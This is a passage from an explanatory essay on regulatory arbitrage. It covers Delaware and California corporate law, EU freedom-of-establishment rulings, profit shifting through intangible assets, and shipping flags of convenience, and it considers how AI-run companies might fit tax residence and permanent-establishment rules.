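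The two measures differ because they record different decisions by different companies. Departures are moves by large, established companies, often made because a controlling owner wants protection from lawsuits. Founders choosing where to form a company usually don't yet have public shareholders who might sue them, and many expect to raise money from investors who already know Delaware law.

The scale also differs. The 33 departures equal less than 1% of the 3,579 American listed companies of similar size registered in any state. If each departing company had paid as much franchise tax as TripAdvisor, Delaware would lose about $8 million a year, or 0.4% of its registration income. Private companies provide about two thirds of that income, according to Verstein.

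A count of formations, however, treats a two-person start-up the same as a giant company. Delaware's share of stock-market launches by value is only 7% because SpaceX, valued at $1.77 trillion, is registered in Texas. The formation data are therefore better evidence about Delaware's income, and the departures about which laws controlling owners prefer. Most AI-run entities would probably start as small private companies and so appear among the formations, but formation data do not show who or what makes a company's decisions.

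### California's section 2115

California claims the power to regulate some corporations formed elsewhere under section 2115 of its Corporations Code. The section applies if more than half of a corporation's business, averaged across property, payroll and sales, is in California and Californians hold more than half of its voting shares. The corporation must then follow California's rules on matters such as electing directors, paying dividends and approving mergers. Companies listed on the main stock exchanges are exempt, so the law does not apply to most of the companies in the Delaware debate.

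Delaware's courts do not accept that California's section 2115 can govern Delaware corporations. In *VantagePoint v. Examen* (2005), an investor held most of one class of shares in Examen, a Delaware corporation that was about to merge. California law would have given that class a separate vote, so the investor could have blocked the merger. The Delaware Supreme Court held that only Delaware law applied, and the merger went ahead. A California appeal court had enforced section 2115 against a Utah corporation in 1982, so the result may depend on which state's court decides first. Many Delaware companies reduce that uncertainty by requiring shareholders to bring internal disputes in Delaware. Within the European Union, the *Centros* judgment of 1999 restricted similar attempts to apply local company law.

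Section 2115 would do little to restrain an AI-run entity, even if it were fully enforced. LoPucki points out that it regulates relations among shareholders, directors and the company, which hardly matter if the directors and shareholders simply carry out a program's instructions. Delaware law would still govern what the entity must disclose about its owners. Section 2115 would not apply to a memberless LLC at all, because it covers only corporations.

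## Letterbox companies in European Union law

Several European countries have tried to apply their own company law to businesses registered elsewhere, as California does. Since 1999 the European Union's highest court has stopped most of these attempts. A company can now register in Luxembourg, keep its only asset in Italy, and still be governed by Luxembourg law on who may sign for it. Critics call such a business a letterbox company, because it may have little more than a postal address in the country where it is registered.

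Two articles of the EU treaties, now numbered 49 and 54, give people and companies freedom of establishment, the right to set up and run a business in another member state on the same terms as that state's nationals. A company qualifies if it was formed under a member state's law and has either its registered office, its central administration or its principal place of business in the Union. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has worked out the details by answering questions from national courts, which then decide the cases themselves.

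### A British company that wanted to leave

The Court's first important ruling, *Daily Mail and General Trust PLC* (1988), concerned an investment company facing a large tax bill. Britain taxed companies that had their central management there. A British company could move its management abroad and remain a British company, but it needed the Treasury's consent to give up its British tax residence. Daily Mail planned to hold its board meetings in the Netherlands, sell assets that had risen in value, and use the money to buy back its own shares. The Netherlands would have taxed only the gains made after the move. The Treasury wanted the company to sell at least some of the assets before it left, and the company sued.

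The Court held that the treaty did not let the company move its management without consent. Companies, unlike people, are "creatures of national law", so the state that creates a company may decide whether it can move its management abroad and still be that state's company. Daily Mail remained free to open a Dutch branch or to transfer its business to a new Dutch company. The ruling gave states considerable power over whether their own companies could leave, but it left open how a state must treat a company created in another state.

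### Companies that arrive from elsewhere

In 1992 the Brydes, a Danish couple living in Denmark, formed a British company called Centros with a share capital of £100, which they never paid in. Its registered office was a friend's home. Denmark required private companies to have DKK 200,000 in paid-up capital, about 200 times as much, and nobody disputed that the couple had formed the company in Britain to avoid this requirement. Centros had never traded. When the Brydes asked to register a Danish branch that would do all of the company's business, the Danish authorities refused.

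In *Centros Ltd v Erhvervs- og Selskabsstyrelsen* (1999), the European Court of Justice ruled that Denmark had breached freedom of establishment by refusing to register a branch of Centros, a British company that did not trade in Britain. The Court held that choosing the member state with the least restrictive company law is not in itself an abuse. Denmark argued that its minimum capital requirement protected creditors, but its authorities admitted that they would have registered the branch if Centros had also traded in Britain, even though Danish creditors would have faced the same risk. The Court also thought creditors had fair warning, since Centros presented itself as a British company. Denmark could still act against fraud if it proved the fraud in the particular case.

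The Court noted that the Brydes had avoided rules on forming companies, not rules on carrying on a trade. The ruling therefore does not exempt a foreign company from the licences its business needs. An online lender could use *Centros* to escape a minimum capital rule that applies to all companies, but would need a different argument against one that applies only to lenders.

Germany went further than Denmark, because its courts applied the real seat approach. Überseering, a Dutch company, owned land in Düsseldorf and hired a German firm to refurbish a garage and a motel there. It claimed about DM 1.16 million for defective work. By then two Germans living in Düsseldorf had bought all its shares, and the German courts held that its real seat had therefore moved to Germany. The courts ruled that it could not sue because it had never incorporated in Germany and so had no legal capacity there,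 even though another German court had ordered it to pay its architects.

The German Federal Court of Justice defended this approach with an argument like LoPucki's, that the founders' choice of law also affects creditors, employees and minority shareholders. In *Überseering* (2002), the CJEU accepted that protecting these groups might justify some restrictions, but not a refusal to recognise the company at all. Germany therefore had to accept the legal capacity Überseering had under Dutch law. The CJEU held that *Daily Mail* did not apply, because that case concerned a company's relations with the state that had created it.

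The Netherlands took a milder approach, recognising foreign companies but imposing extra duties on any that did almost all their business in the Netherlands and had no real connection with the country where they were formed. Such a company had to call itself "formally foreign" on its documents and have at least €18,000 in capital, and its directors were personally liable until it did. Inspire Art, an art dealer, was formed in England, but its only director lived in The Hague and, according to the Amsterdam Chamber of Commerce, it traded only in the Netherlands.

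In *Inspire Art* (2003), the Court held that a host state could not add these conditions. According to *Have the Dikes Collapsed?* (2004), some of the Dutch provisions conflicted with an EU directive on what branches must disclose, while others restricted freedom of establishment. Kersting and Schindler, in *The ECJ's Inspire Art Decision of 30 September 2003*, conclude that a host state must treat a foreign company as subject to its home state's company law, without adjusting the company to local company law. Host states already could not turn letterbox companies away, and after this ruling they could not impose their own minimum capital requirements on them either.

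### A stricter test for tax

Three years later the Court appeared much less tolerant. The British group Cadbury Schweppes had a finance subsidiary in Dublin, where tax was lower. British rules on controlled foreign companies let the tax authorities add a foreign subsidiary's profits to those of its British parent if the parent owned more than half of it and the subsidiary paid less than three quarters of the tax Britain would have charged.

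In *Cadbury Schweppes* (2006), the Court held that freedom of establishment allowed Britain to apply those rules only to "wholly artificial arrangements" intended to escape British tax. Britain could not apply them to a subsidiary that was really established in Ireland and did genuine business there, even if the group had chosen Ireland for its tax rate. Evidence of real establishment, such as premises, staff and equipment, had to be objective and open to checking by outsiders. The Court gave a letterbox subsidiary as an example of an arrangement that might fail this test. The ruling confirmed that a tax authority may disregard a subsidiary that exists only on paper.

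### Changing nationality

The next cases concerned existing companies that wanted to move. In *Cartesio* (2008), a Hungarian limited partnership asked to transfer its head office to Italy and remain Hungarian. The Court let Hungary refuse, for the same reason as in *Daily Mail*. But it added that a state may not force a company into liquidation for wanting to convert into a company of another member state, if that state's law allows the conversion. Brunk (2017), in *Freedom of establishment after Polbud*, calls this an aside, since Cartesio had not asked to become Italian. Even so, it gave companies a way to move that Daily Mail had not had, provided they gave up their original legal form.

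*VALE* (2012) concerned the duties of the state a company moves to. An Italian construction company left the Rome register to become a Hungarian company, but the Hungarian courts would not record it as the new company's predecessor, because Hungarian law allowed only Hungarian companies to convert. The Court held that a state which lets its own companies convert must offer the same to companies from other member states. The state may set the procedure, but the procedure must be no less favourable than the domestic one and must not make conversion excessively difficult.

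Before the Polbud case, many lawyers still believed that a company converting into a foreign one needed some real business in its new country. Polbud, a Polish company, moved its registered office to Luxembourg, became a Luxembourg company called Consoil Geotechnik in 2013, and asked to be removed from the Polish register. Poland insisted that it first go through liquidation, which would have meant paying its debts and selling its assets. Polbud said at the hearing that it had intended to move its head office as well, but the CJEU answered on the Polish court's assumption that only the registered office had moved.

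In *Polbud* (2017), the Court held that freedom of establishment covers such a conversion even if the company does all its business in the country it is leaving, provided it meets the new country's test for belonging to its legal system. Each member state sets that test for itself. Poland could protect creditors, employees and minority shareholders, but not by requiring liquidation regardless of whether they were at risk. Bank guarantees, for example, could have protected creditors while burdening the company less. If the country of destination requires only a registered address, the country of origin can no longer demand more.

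### The castle near Rome

After these rulings, real seat countries had to recognise foreign companies, but some still applied their own law to how those companies were run. Italy did so whenever a company had its administration or its main business there. In 2004 an Italian company whose only asset was the Castello di Tor Crescenza, near Rome, became a Luxembourg company called STE. Its sole director later gave an outsider a general power to act for it, and in 2012 the outsider transferred the castle to another company, which passed it to Edil Work 2. STE then sued to get the castle back, arguing that the power was invalid under Italian law, which allowed a board to delegate only to its own members.

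The Italian Supreme Court asked whether it could apply Italian law to management decisions of this kind. In *Edil Work 2* (2024), the CJEU said it could not do so as a general rule. The CJEU reasoned that STE might otherwise have to satisfy both Luxembourg and Italian law, and that applying Italian law automatically made it impossible to check whether any creditor, employee or minority shareholder was at risk. In May 2025 the Italian Supreme Court therefore held that Luxembourg law governed the power of attorney, as RDIPP's *The Italian Supreme Court on EU freedom of establishment for companies* (2025) reports.

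EAPIL's *A Conflict-of-Laws Rule for Companies at Last?* (2024) considers the judgment the end of the real seat approach for companies from the European Economic Area (the EU, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein). A country can still apply particular rules that protect vulnerable groups, but it must identify and justify each one. In a comment on the post, the lawyer Gilles Cuniberti objects that Luxembourg itself follows the real seat approach, so it would probably have referred the matter back to Italian law, and STE would have faced only one set of rules. The Court did not examine this. The objection weakens the argument from double regulation in this case, but not the separate argument that the Italian rule was too broad.

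### Can the two lines be reconciled?

A company can therefore demand recognition throughout the Union even if it has only an address in Luxembourg, but tax authorities may ignore a subsidiary that exists only as an address in Dublin. The Court saw no contradiction between these positions and repeated both in *Edil Work 2*. It held that states may act against wholly artificial arrangements designed to avoid tax on profits earned in their territory, and that registering where the law is more favourable is not in itself an abuse.

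The results are compatible because the two groups of cases concern different questions. Company law cases concern whether a company exists and which country's law governs it internally, and a state may treat registration as a sufficient tie for these purposes. Tax cases concern where profits were earned, and registration is poor evidence of that. When Britain adds an empty subsidiary's profits to its parent's, the subsidiary still exists and can own property and sue.

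The Court's reasoning in tax cases is harder to reconcile with its reasoning on company conversions. In tax cases, it has treated establishment as actually doing business in another country through a lasting presence there. Juliane Kokott, who advised the Court in *Polbud* as its independent Advocate General before it ruled, wanted to apply that idea to conversions. According to Brunk, she argued that companies may choose where to do business but have no separate right to choose the law that applies to them. Under her approach, a converting company would have had to intend at least a small amount of real activity in its new country.

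Kokott's view fits the ordinary meaning of "establishment" better than the Court's. It can also be reconciled with *Centros*, because the British company in that case wanted to do real business in Denmark, whereas Polbud was only going to register in Luxembourg. But it would have kept an odd distinction between new and existing companies. Founders could register a company in Luxembourg on the first day and run it from Poland, but an existing Polish company could not reach the same position by converting. Brunk calls the law before *Polbud* "somewhat arbitrary" for this reason. The Court removed the distinction by letting both groups choose their company law. Denying both groups that choice would have meant overruling *Centros*.

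### What founders did with the freedom

Marco Becht, Colin Mayer and Hannes Wagner measured the first response in *Where Do Firms Incorporate?* (2008). They used register data on more than two million companies formed in Britain and identified those from abroad by their directors' location. They then compared formations before and after the rulings, and founders from EU countries with founders from countries the rulings did not bind. Between 2003 and 2006, founders from other EU countries set up more than 67,000 British private companies, including over 41,000 by founders from Germany. The increase was concentrated among EU founders and was larger where the home country required more minimum capital or made formation expensive.

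A director's address does not show where a company trades, so some of the 67,000 may have had real business in Britain. But the link with minimum capital is persuasive evidence that many founders were doing what the Brydes had done. A German GmbH needed €25,000 in capital, while a British private company needed almost none. Specialist agents sold ready-made British companies to people with no other connection to the country.

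Governments responded by relaxing their own rules. France abolished its minimum capital requirement for small limited companies in 2003, and in November 2008 Germany introduced a version of the GmbH that needs only €1 of capital. Wolf-Georg Ringe found in 2013 that German formations of British companies had been falling since 2006, before the German reform, and that Austrian ones fell in a similar way although Austria had not changed its law. The reform therefore does not explain the decline. A more plausible explanation is that founders discovered the burdens of running a British company, such as annual filings in English and suspicious banks.

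After Brexit, British companies lost the freedom of establishment that the EU treaties had given them, with effect from the end of 2020. In 2021, an appeal court in Munich applied the real seat approach to a British company run from Germany. The owners of such companies could therefore be personally liable for the companies' debts, even though they had not moved or changed anything.

The European competition differed a good deal from Delaware's. It mainly involved small private firms that wanted to incorporate cheaply, and Britain earned little from them because it charges no franchise tax. The minimum capital rule that it undermined was also of doubtful value. In *Überseering* the British and Dutch governments, among others, questioned whether the rule protects creditors effectively, and a company can spend its capital the day after it registers. Employee representation on company boards,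 which German law requires in large companies, is a more serious loss if companies can avoid it by registering abroad.

### An abuse check for companies that move

EU legislators had long left these questions to the Court. *Cross Border Mobility of Companies in the EU* says that several company law proposals, including one on moving a registered office, failed because national legal traditions differed deeply. Legislators then adopted Directive 2019/2121, which sets a common procedure for cross-border conversions, mergers and divisions. Creditors can ask for safeguards, and shareholders who oppose a conversion can sell their shares for cash. A larger company may also have to negotiate with its employees about their seats on the board.

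The directive also requires an abuse check before a company can convert. An authority in the country the company is leaving has three months, or longer in complex cases, to examine the plan. It must refuse a certificate if the conversion has an abusive or fraudulent purpose aimed at evading or circumventing the law, or a criminal purpose. The Commission's 2018 draft would have required authorities to look for an "artificial arrangement", a phrase close to the wording of the tax cases, but it was left out of the final text.

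Economic substance still matters as evidence. The directive's preamble lists facts that an authority can consider, such as where the company has its staff and assets and where it pays tax. Real activity in the new country suggests no abuse, but a lack of activity is not decisive, since *Polbud* rules out a general presumption of fraud. The outcome therefore depends heavily on how thoroughly each national authority investigates. The check also does not apply to founders who register abroad from the start, as the Brydes did.

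### The abandoned tax proposal

In December 2021 the Commission proposed a directive, known as Unshell, that would have used a checklist to identify artificial arrangements. A company would have had to report on its substance if it met three conditions in the previous two years: more than 75% of its income was passive, such as interest, dividends or royalties; most of its activity crossed borders; and it had outsourced its administration and its important decisions. It would then have had to show that it had its own premises, an active bank account in the EU, and either a suitably qualified local director or mainly local staff. A company that failed to show this would have been presumed to be a shell and, unless it rebutted that presumption, would have lost benefits under tax treaties and EU tax directives.

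EU tax laws need the agreement of every member state, and governments never agreed on this proposal. Some thought it duplicated existing reporting rules. Finance ministers ended their work on it in June 2025, and the Commission later listed it for withdrawal. The test from *Cadbury Schweppes* still applies, but tax authorities have to prove artificiality case by case. A checklist would have been easier to enforce but also easier to satisfy on paper, since a company can rent an office and hire a director.

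### EU Inc.

On 18 March 2026 the Commission proposed the EU Inc., a new type of company that founders could register in any member state. Its rules would form an optional "28th regime" alongside those of the 27 member states. According to Hallak's *The 28th regime corporate legal framework*, the EU Inc. would have no minimum capital, so there would be no equivalent of the Danish rule that the Brydes avoided. Registration would be entirely online and, under the Commission's preferred design, would take no more than 48 hours and cost at most €100. Existing companies could convert to the new form.

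Business groups mostly support the plan. BusinessEurope, an employers' federation, welcomed that the plan uses a directly applicable regulation and opens the new form to every company. Allied for Startups also saw improvements but regretted that national registers and courts would still apply the rules, perhaps in different ways. This complaint is well founded, because national law would govern everything the regulation leaves out. Founders would still have a reason to compare countries, although the differences would be smaller.

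Trade unions fear that companies will compare labour protections too. In September 2025, before there was a proposal, the European Trade Union Institute argued that the new form was unnecessary and could create more letterbox companies. It asked for precise limits on which firms could qualify, rules against shell companies, and safeguards for collective bargaining and employee participation. The Commission did not limit the form to innovative firms. It left labour law out of the proposal, as BusinessEurope had wanted, but this answers only part of the objection. The European Parliament's version, adopted in January 2026, would apply the employee participation rules of the country where the company is registered. A firm operating in Germany could then register in a country that gives employees no board seats, unless the further safeguards Parliament asked for prevented it.

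The EU's power to create the new form in this way is also disputed. The Commission relies on Article 114 of the treaty, which lets a majority of governments adopt laws that bring national rules closer together. In 2006, the CJEU held that an earlier EU company form, the European Cooperative Society, could not be based on that article because it added a new form without changing national laws. It needed a different article, which requires unanimity. The Commission replies that EU Inc. would align national laws in several respects. Parliament preferred a directive requiring every country to write the same company form into its own law, which is legally safer but slower.

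EU leaders asked Parliament and the Council, where national governments vote, to agree on the law by the end of 2026. Founders cannot use the new company form until both approve the law.

### A company run by software

The CJEU has not ruled on whether a company run by software can rely on freedom of establishment, but the existing cases suggest that it often could. Eligibility under the treaty depends on where a company was formed and whether it has a registered office or another listed tie in the Union, not on who makes its decisions. No member state would have to create such a company or accept its conversion, since *Polbud* lets each state set its own conditions, such as requiring a human director. But if one member state accepted it, *Überseering* would oblige the others to recognise its legal capacity. After *Edil Work 2*, a country that wanted a human in charge of every company operating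 there would have to show that the rule protected creditors, employees or some other important public interest, and that no less restrictive rule would be enough. The lack of anyone to question at an AI-run lender would give a government a better argument than the Brydes' unpaid £100 did. A memberless entity might have more trouble qualifying, because the treaty excludes non-profit-making bodies, and Bayern's vending machines that sell at cost could well count as one.

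## Moving profits and intangible assets to tax havens

When a company registers in another country, that country's company law applies to it, but registration alone rarely decides which country can tax its profits, as *Cadbury Schweppes* showed. Multinational groups lower their tax mainly through sales, loans and licensing deals between their own companies. By choosing the terms of these deals, a group can record its profit in a company that pays little tax without moving its customers or staff.

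### How a group moves profit

Gidron, Wier and Zucman describe three methods of shifting profits in *Global profit shifting, 1975–2023*. A subsidiary in a high-tax country can sell cheaply to a sister company in a tax haven, or buy from it at inflated prices. It can borrow from the sister company and deduct the interest. Or the group can have the haven company own an intangible asset, such as a patent, trademark or algorithm, and charge the group's other companies royalties for using it. Each payment is a cost in the high-tax country and income in the haven, so the group's total profit before tax stays the same.

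The yearly gain is:

gain = (high rate − low rate) × profit shifted − costs

Suppose a software group earns $100 million a year from customers in a country that taxes profit at 25%. It transfers its copyrights to a subsidiary in a haven with a 5% rate, and its operating company pays that subsidiary an $80 million royalty. Lawyers, accountants and a small office in the haven cost $2 million a year.

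| | Without the royalty | With the royalty |
|---|---|---|
| Profit in the high-tax country | $100 million | $20 million |
| Tax at 25% | $25 million | $5 million |
| Profit in the haven | $0 | $80 million |
| Tax at 5% | $0 | $4 million |
| Total tax | $25 million | $9 million |

The tax bill falls by $16 million, and the group keeps $14 million of that after costs (ignoring any tax deduction for them). It would have to shift more than $10 million a year to save more than it spends, which is one reason small firms seldom do this. If the high-tax country withheld 10% of royalties paid abroad, the gain would fall to $6 million. A 15% minimum tax on the haven profits, like the one many countries began to introduce in 2024, would have the same effect.

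The main legal limit is the arm's length principle, which requires companies in a group to charge each other what unrelated companies would charge. The rules on these internal prices are called transfer pricing rules. An inspector can check the price of copper against the market, but may find no comparable sale for core technology, because independent firms rarely sell theirs to each other. Gidron and colleagues add that tax agencies lack the capacity to enforce the principle fully, and that its meaning is often unclear for intangible assets.

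### Apple's Irish companies

Apple used an arrangement of this kind in Ireland for more than two decades. One Irish company, Apple Sales International (ASI), bought Apple products from manufacturers and sold them in Europe, the Middle East, Africa and India. Another, Apple Operations Europe, made some of Apple's computers. Apple Inc. in California owned the intellectual property. Lexxion's *Although Member States Are Free to Determine their Tax Systems* describes a cost-sharing agreement under which the Irish companies helped pay for research and received royalty-free licences to use the results. Legally, a customer in a Madrid shop was buying a phone from ASI, so the profit arose in Ireland.

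Ireland taxed very little of this profit. Irish law at the time could treat a company managed abroad as non-resident even if it was incorporated in Ireland, while American law based residence on the place of incorporation. As a result, neither country treated the two companies as tax residents, and Ireland taxed only the profits of their Irish branches. In a 1991 ruling, the Irish authorities agreed to set the profit of ASI's branch at 12.5% of its operating costs, excluding goods for resale. A 2007 ruling also based the branch's profit on operating costs, so selling more phones did not in itself increase the taxable profit.

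The rest of the profit went to ASI's "head office". According to the European Commission's *State aid* (2016), this office had no staff or premises, was not based in any country, and did nothing except hold occasional board meetings. In 2011 ASI recorded about €16 billion in profit, of which Ireland treated about €50 million as taxable. The company paid less than €10 million in tax, an effective rate of about 0.05%.

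In 2016 the Commission decided that the rulings were unlawful state aid, a selective advantage that a government gives to particular firms. It ordered Ireland to recover up to €13 billion plus interest. Ireland and Apple challenged the decision, and the EU's General Court annulled it in 2020. On 10 September 2024 the CJEU overturned that judgment and upheld the Commission's decision.

The Court of Justice of the European Union held that Irish law required a comparison between each company's Irish branch and its own head office (*Tax rulings*, 2024). Executives in California directed much of the business, but the Court disregarded what they did for Apple Inc. because it was a separate company. That left the branches with real functions and the head offices with almost none, so the profits from the licences belonged to the branches. Ireland was to collect about €14.1 billion, including interest,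 from an escrow account (Anderson, Baeten and colleagues, *Your Homework Will Be Graded*, 2024).

The barrister Timothy Lyons, in *European Commission v Ireland* (2025), criticises the CJEU's treatment of Irish law. An Irish precedent allowed the authorities to attribute property to a branch only if the branch controlled it, and the General Court had found that the Commission never tried to show this. ASI's branch had no employees until 2012. Lyons suggests that the CJEU should have sent the case back for further fact-finding, as its Advocate General recommended. This is a serious objection to the conclusion that Ireland misapplied its own law, but it does not make it more plausible that the head offices generated €16 billion in profit.

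The judgment does not prohibit the general method. The Commission did not challenge Ireland's low corporate tax rate or Apple's decision to record its European sales there. Apple changed its structure in 2015, and Ireland has repealed the rules that left the head offices' profits untaxed.

### How much profit moves

Company accounts are a poor guide to the scale of profit shifting because many havens do not publish them. *The Missing Profits of Nations* (Tørsløv, Wier and Zucman, 2022) reports that Apple made €55.3 billion worldwide in 2016, but that the profits recorded for its subsidiaries in Orbis, a large commercial database of company accounts, added up to only €2 billion. The paper therefore uses official statistics on the wages and profits of foreign-owned firms in each country.

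In high-tax countries, foreign-owned firms typically earned 20 to 30 cents of profit per dollar of wages, slightly less than local firms. In Ireland in 2015, they earned about $8. The method assumes that without profit shifting they would have earned about 50 cents, as local Irish firms did, so it counts the other $7.50 as shifted. Across all havens, shifted profits came to $616 billion, or 36% of the profits that multinationals made outside their home countries.

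A weakness of the wage comparison is that a foreign-owned factory may simply be more profitable than a local café. But Tørsløv and colleagues found that differences in capital intensity explained at most 10% of the gap. As a check, they measured unusually large flows of royalties, fees and interest into havens, totaling $649 billion. This figure is good evidence for the overall scale because it comes from different data and does not depend on the wage comparison.

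The main statistical criticism concerns double counting. If a Dutch holding company owns an Irish subsidiary that earns $100 million, the same profit may appear in both companies' accounts, and adding them gives $200 million. In *Double counting accounting* (2020), Blouin and Robinson showed that this error had inflated influential estimates based on American data. Gidron and colleagues reply that the national accounts and foreign-affiliate statistics behind the 36% figure do not count profits twice. If they are right, the criticism mainly affects other estimates.

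In *The “Missing Profits of Nations” Mistakes Tax Competition for Tax Evasion*, Hodge argues that the figure reflects tax competition rather than tax evasion, because most of the profit leaving high-tax European countries goes to other European countries. Profit shifting need not involve evasion, but the governments lose the revenue either way. Tørsløv and colleagues also found that about half of the profit shifted out of EU countries eventually leaves the EU.

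In the newest estimates, Gidron and colleagues put the shifted share at 34% of foreign profits in 2023, which cost governments about 8% of their corporate tax revenue. The share peaked just before an American tax reform took effect in 2018, and American multinationals account for the entire decline since then. The reform cut the federal corporate tax rate from 35% to 21%, so by the formula above, the gain from moving a dollar to a haven with a 5% tax rate fell from 30 cents to 16 cents before costs. The reform also introduced measures against profit shifting, so the rate cut may explain only part of the decline.

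The long-term trend is less certain, though both the earlier and the new estimates show a very large increase. Wier and Zucman earlier estimated that the share rose from below 2% in the 1970s to 37% by 2019 (Fortune, 2023). The new series puts it at 4% in 1975, and its figures before 2015 rely on extra assumptions.

### Software and model weights

Software suits royalty arrangements because it can earn a great deal and a corporate group can transfer its ownership by contract, without moving engineers or computers. The same is true of model weights, the numbers an AI model learns in training that determine how it responds. Whether copyright protects weights is unsettled, but a company can keep them secret and license access to them.

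Pricing the transferred assets is the hardest part for tax authorities. In 2010 Facebook transferred rights to its technology and user base outside the United States and Canada to an Irish subsidiary. It valued them at about $6.3 billion, but the US tax authority later argued for roughly $20 billion. In 2025 the US Tax Court set a value much closer to Facebook's.

Model weights could be even harder to price. Their value depends on how good the model turns out to be and how soon a better one replaces it. A group could transfer rights to a future model to a company in a tax haven before training the model, when a low valuation is easiest to defend. American law reduces this advantage by letting the authorities revise the price of an intangible asset based on the income it later earns. But they would still have to separate the income due to the weights from the income due to the brand, computing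 power and sales effort.

Legal ownership of an intangible asset is no longer enough to justify keeping all the profit from it in a haven. Since 2015 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has advised tax authorities to look at which companies develop, maintain, protect and exploit the asset, and which of them control the risks. A haven company therefore needs qualified people to justify a large share of the profit. The law firm MinterEllison's *AI and tax* points out that Australia's evidence requirements assume that people make the decisions. If an AI system can develop software and manage the work, a haven company might claim those functions with hardly any staff. Tax authorities could argue that the work belongs to whoever sets the system's goals and can stop it. That argument is persuasive as long as those people exist and the authorities can find them.

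### Where is a program managed?

In *Bywater Investments* (2016), the High Court of Australia applied the place of management test to several companies with directors abroad. It held that the companies were resident in Australia because the directors were only carrying out the decisions of an accountant in Sydney. The court could disregard the directors' location because the decisions were made by a person in an identifiable place.

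A company managed by a program running in several data centres may have no person whose location determines its tax residence. The program's provider might send one request to Virginia and the next to Finland, depending on which machines are free. If a data centre counted as the place of management, where the company pays tax would depend on the provider's scheduling software, and the company could choose its residence by renting different machines. It would be better to use the location of the people who can change the program, but they may be engineers at an outside supplier who know nothing about the company.

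*Place of Effective Management in the Digital Economy*, an article in the tax journal *Intertax*, points out that the test assumes a company's major decisions are made in one place, whereas companies that rely on algorithms and AI may spread them over many. The article considers whether tax law needs another factor for connecting a company to a country. Tax treaties have traditionally used the same test to decide between two countries that both claim a company as resident. Since 2017 the OECD's model treaty has instead asked the two tax authorities to settle such cases by agreement, but this does not help when neither country has a claim.

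The fullest proposal is *Spiritus Ex Machina* (2019), by the Brazilian tax scholar Lucas de Lima Carvalho. It considers AI systems that humans do not control and that manage their own resources. It identifies two problems: "disappearing income", which belongs to no legal person, and "powerlessness to tax", which arises when no country can claim the recipient as a resident. Bayern's memberless LLC would largely solve the first problem, since the company would own the income. But it would create a smaller one, because American regulations base an LLC's tax treatment on whether it has one owner or several, and do not cover an LLC with none.

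De Lima Carvalho (2019), in *The International Taxation of Autonomous Artificial Intelligence (AAI)*, proposes a two-stage test for the second problem. An AI system would be resident where it has its primary place of business, so one that runs a single factory would be resident in the factory's country even if its servers were elsewhere. If a system had no primary place of business, every country would treat it as resident in a "single virtual jurisdiction" and tax the income it earned in that country under common rules. De Lima Carvalho accepts that countries acting alone might tax such systems more heavily than other foreign businesses, and leaves open how existing treaties would apply. The first stage is practical and close to what courts already do. The second would need wide international agreement, and any country that stayed out could attract these systems by offering them ordinary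 residence at a low tax rate.

Few AI-run companies would lack a tax residence, because most countries consider both where a company is incorporated and where it is managed, as Bloomberg Tax notes. The more likely problem is that such a company is resident only in a tax haven. If it has no manager in any high-tax country under the management test, its profits are taxed at the haven's rate.

### Servers, staff and taxable branches

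Under tax treaties, a country can tax part of a foreign company's profit if the company has a permanent establishment there, meaning a lasting office or other fixed place of business. A person who regularly makes contracts on the company's behalf can also create one. A fixed place need not have staff. Under the OECD's 1999 draft guidance, as summarised by San José State University, a website cannot be a permanent establishment, but automated equipment can be one even if nobody on site operates it. *Bearing of Human Presence on constitution of a Fixed Place Permanent Establishment* describes a German company that wanted its server in Switzerland to count as a permanent establishment so that Switzerland, rather than Germany, would tax the server's profit. The German tax authorities refused, but a tax court agreed with the company even though no one attended the server.

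Deciding how much profit belongs to an unattended server is harder. Blumers and Kahle (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Unstaffed PEs*, explain that German rules assign the profit of an unstaffed establishment to the place where the staff responsible for it are. Other OECD members let the country where the equipment is located tax it. Because of this mismatch, either both countries tax the same profit or neither does. If a program is responsible for the server, there are no staff whose location can determine where the profit belongs under the German rules.

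Some governments may gain taxing rights from rules they wrote for other reasons. Several Southeast Asian countries require certain data to stay on their territory, which can force a foreign AI provider to install equipment there. *Data Localization as Tax Nexus* (Bowler Smith and Le, 2026), a study of Vietnam, Indonesia, Myanmar, Cambodia and Laos, found that such dedicated equipment can count as a permanent establishment. A provider that can serve those countries from abroad does not create a permanent establishment in this way.

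The rule about people who make contracts could matter more as AI systems take over sales. A human representative who regularly closes deals in France can give a foreign company a taxable presence there. An AI agent that negotiates the same deals is not legally a person, and it may run on rented machines in another country. Lucas Gribinski argues in Tax Notes International (2026) that the OECD's definition does not work for autonomous AI. Unless countries change it, a company in a tax haven could sell to French customers through such an agent and owe France no tax on its profits. It would still have to charge French value added tax on most sales to consumers.

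## Flags of convenience in shipping

Open registries attract ships much as tax havens attract profits. A shipowner in Athens can put a tanker on Liberia's register and hire a crew from the Philippines. Liberia's rules on safety and working conditions then apply on board, although the tanker may never visit Liberia. Shipowners have used this kind of arbitrage for about a century, and in that time other countries have found a partial remedy.

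### Why a ship has a nationality

No country owns the high seas, so no country's law applies there based on location alone. Instead, international law gives each ship the nationality of the state whose flag it flies. On the high seas, this flag state has exclusive jurisdiction over the ship, with few exceptions. A ship without a nationality lacks this protection, so any country's warships may board it.

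The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS) requires a flag state to keep a register, have qualified surveyors check its ships, make sure that officers are competent, regulate the crew's working conditions and investigate serious accidents. Many flag states leave the surveys to classification societies, private bodies that inspect ships and certify their condition. Cavalcanti de Mello Filho (2025), in *From ‘Flags of Convenience’ to ‘Flags of Deceit’*, ties the flag state's exclusive jurisdiction to these duties, arguing that a state can keep others from policing its ships because it has agreed to police them itself.

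### Separating the flag from the owner

Each state decides which ships it will register. Traditional maritime countries generally wanted owners, and often crews, to be their own nationals. Panama did not, and in 1922 an American company moved two liners to the Panamanian flag so they could serve alcohol during Prohibition. Liberia opened its registry in 1948 with the help of Edward Stettinius, a former US secretary of state. Lower taxes and lighter rules drew many more owners to these flags after the Second World War. Trade unions objected that such distant registries could not enforce safety and labour standards.

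By January 2026 Liberia had 18% of the world fleet's carrying capacity, Panama 14% and the Marshall Islands 13%, according to UNCTAD's *Maritime and other transport* (2026). The largest owners were in Greece, China and Japan. Estimates of the total share under open registries depend on which registries are counted as open. ISL's *Over 55% of the global merchant fleet sails under an open flag* counts only the ten largest, while Cavalcanti de Mello Filho puts the share above 70%.

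Ships can change flag quickly. According to allAfrica's *Liberia Widens Lead As World's Top Ship Registry* (2026), Panama's fleet shrank by 15% in the first eight months of 2026, while Liberia's and the Marshall Islands' each grew by 8.7%. A registry that depends on fees therefore has to worry about losing shipowners, as Delaware does about losing companies.

### The genuine link

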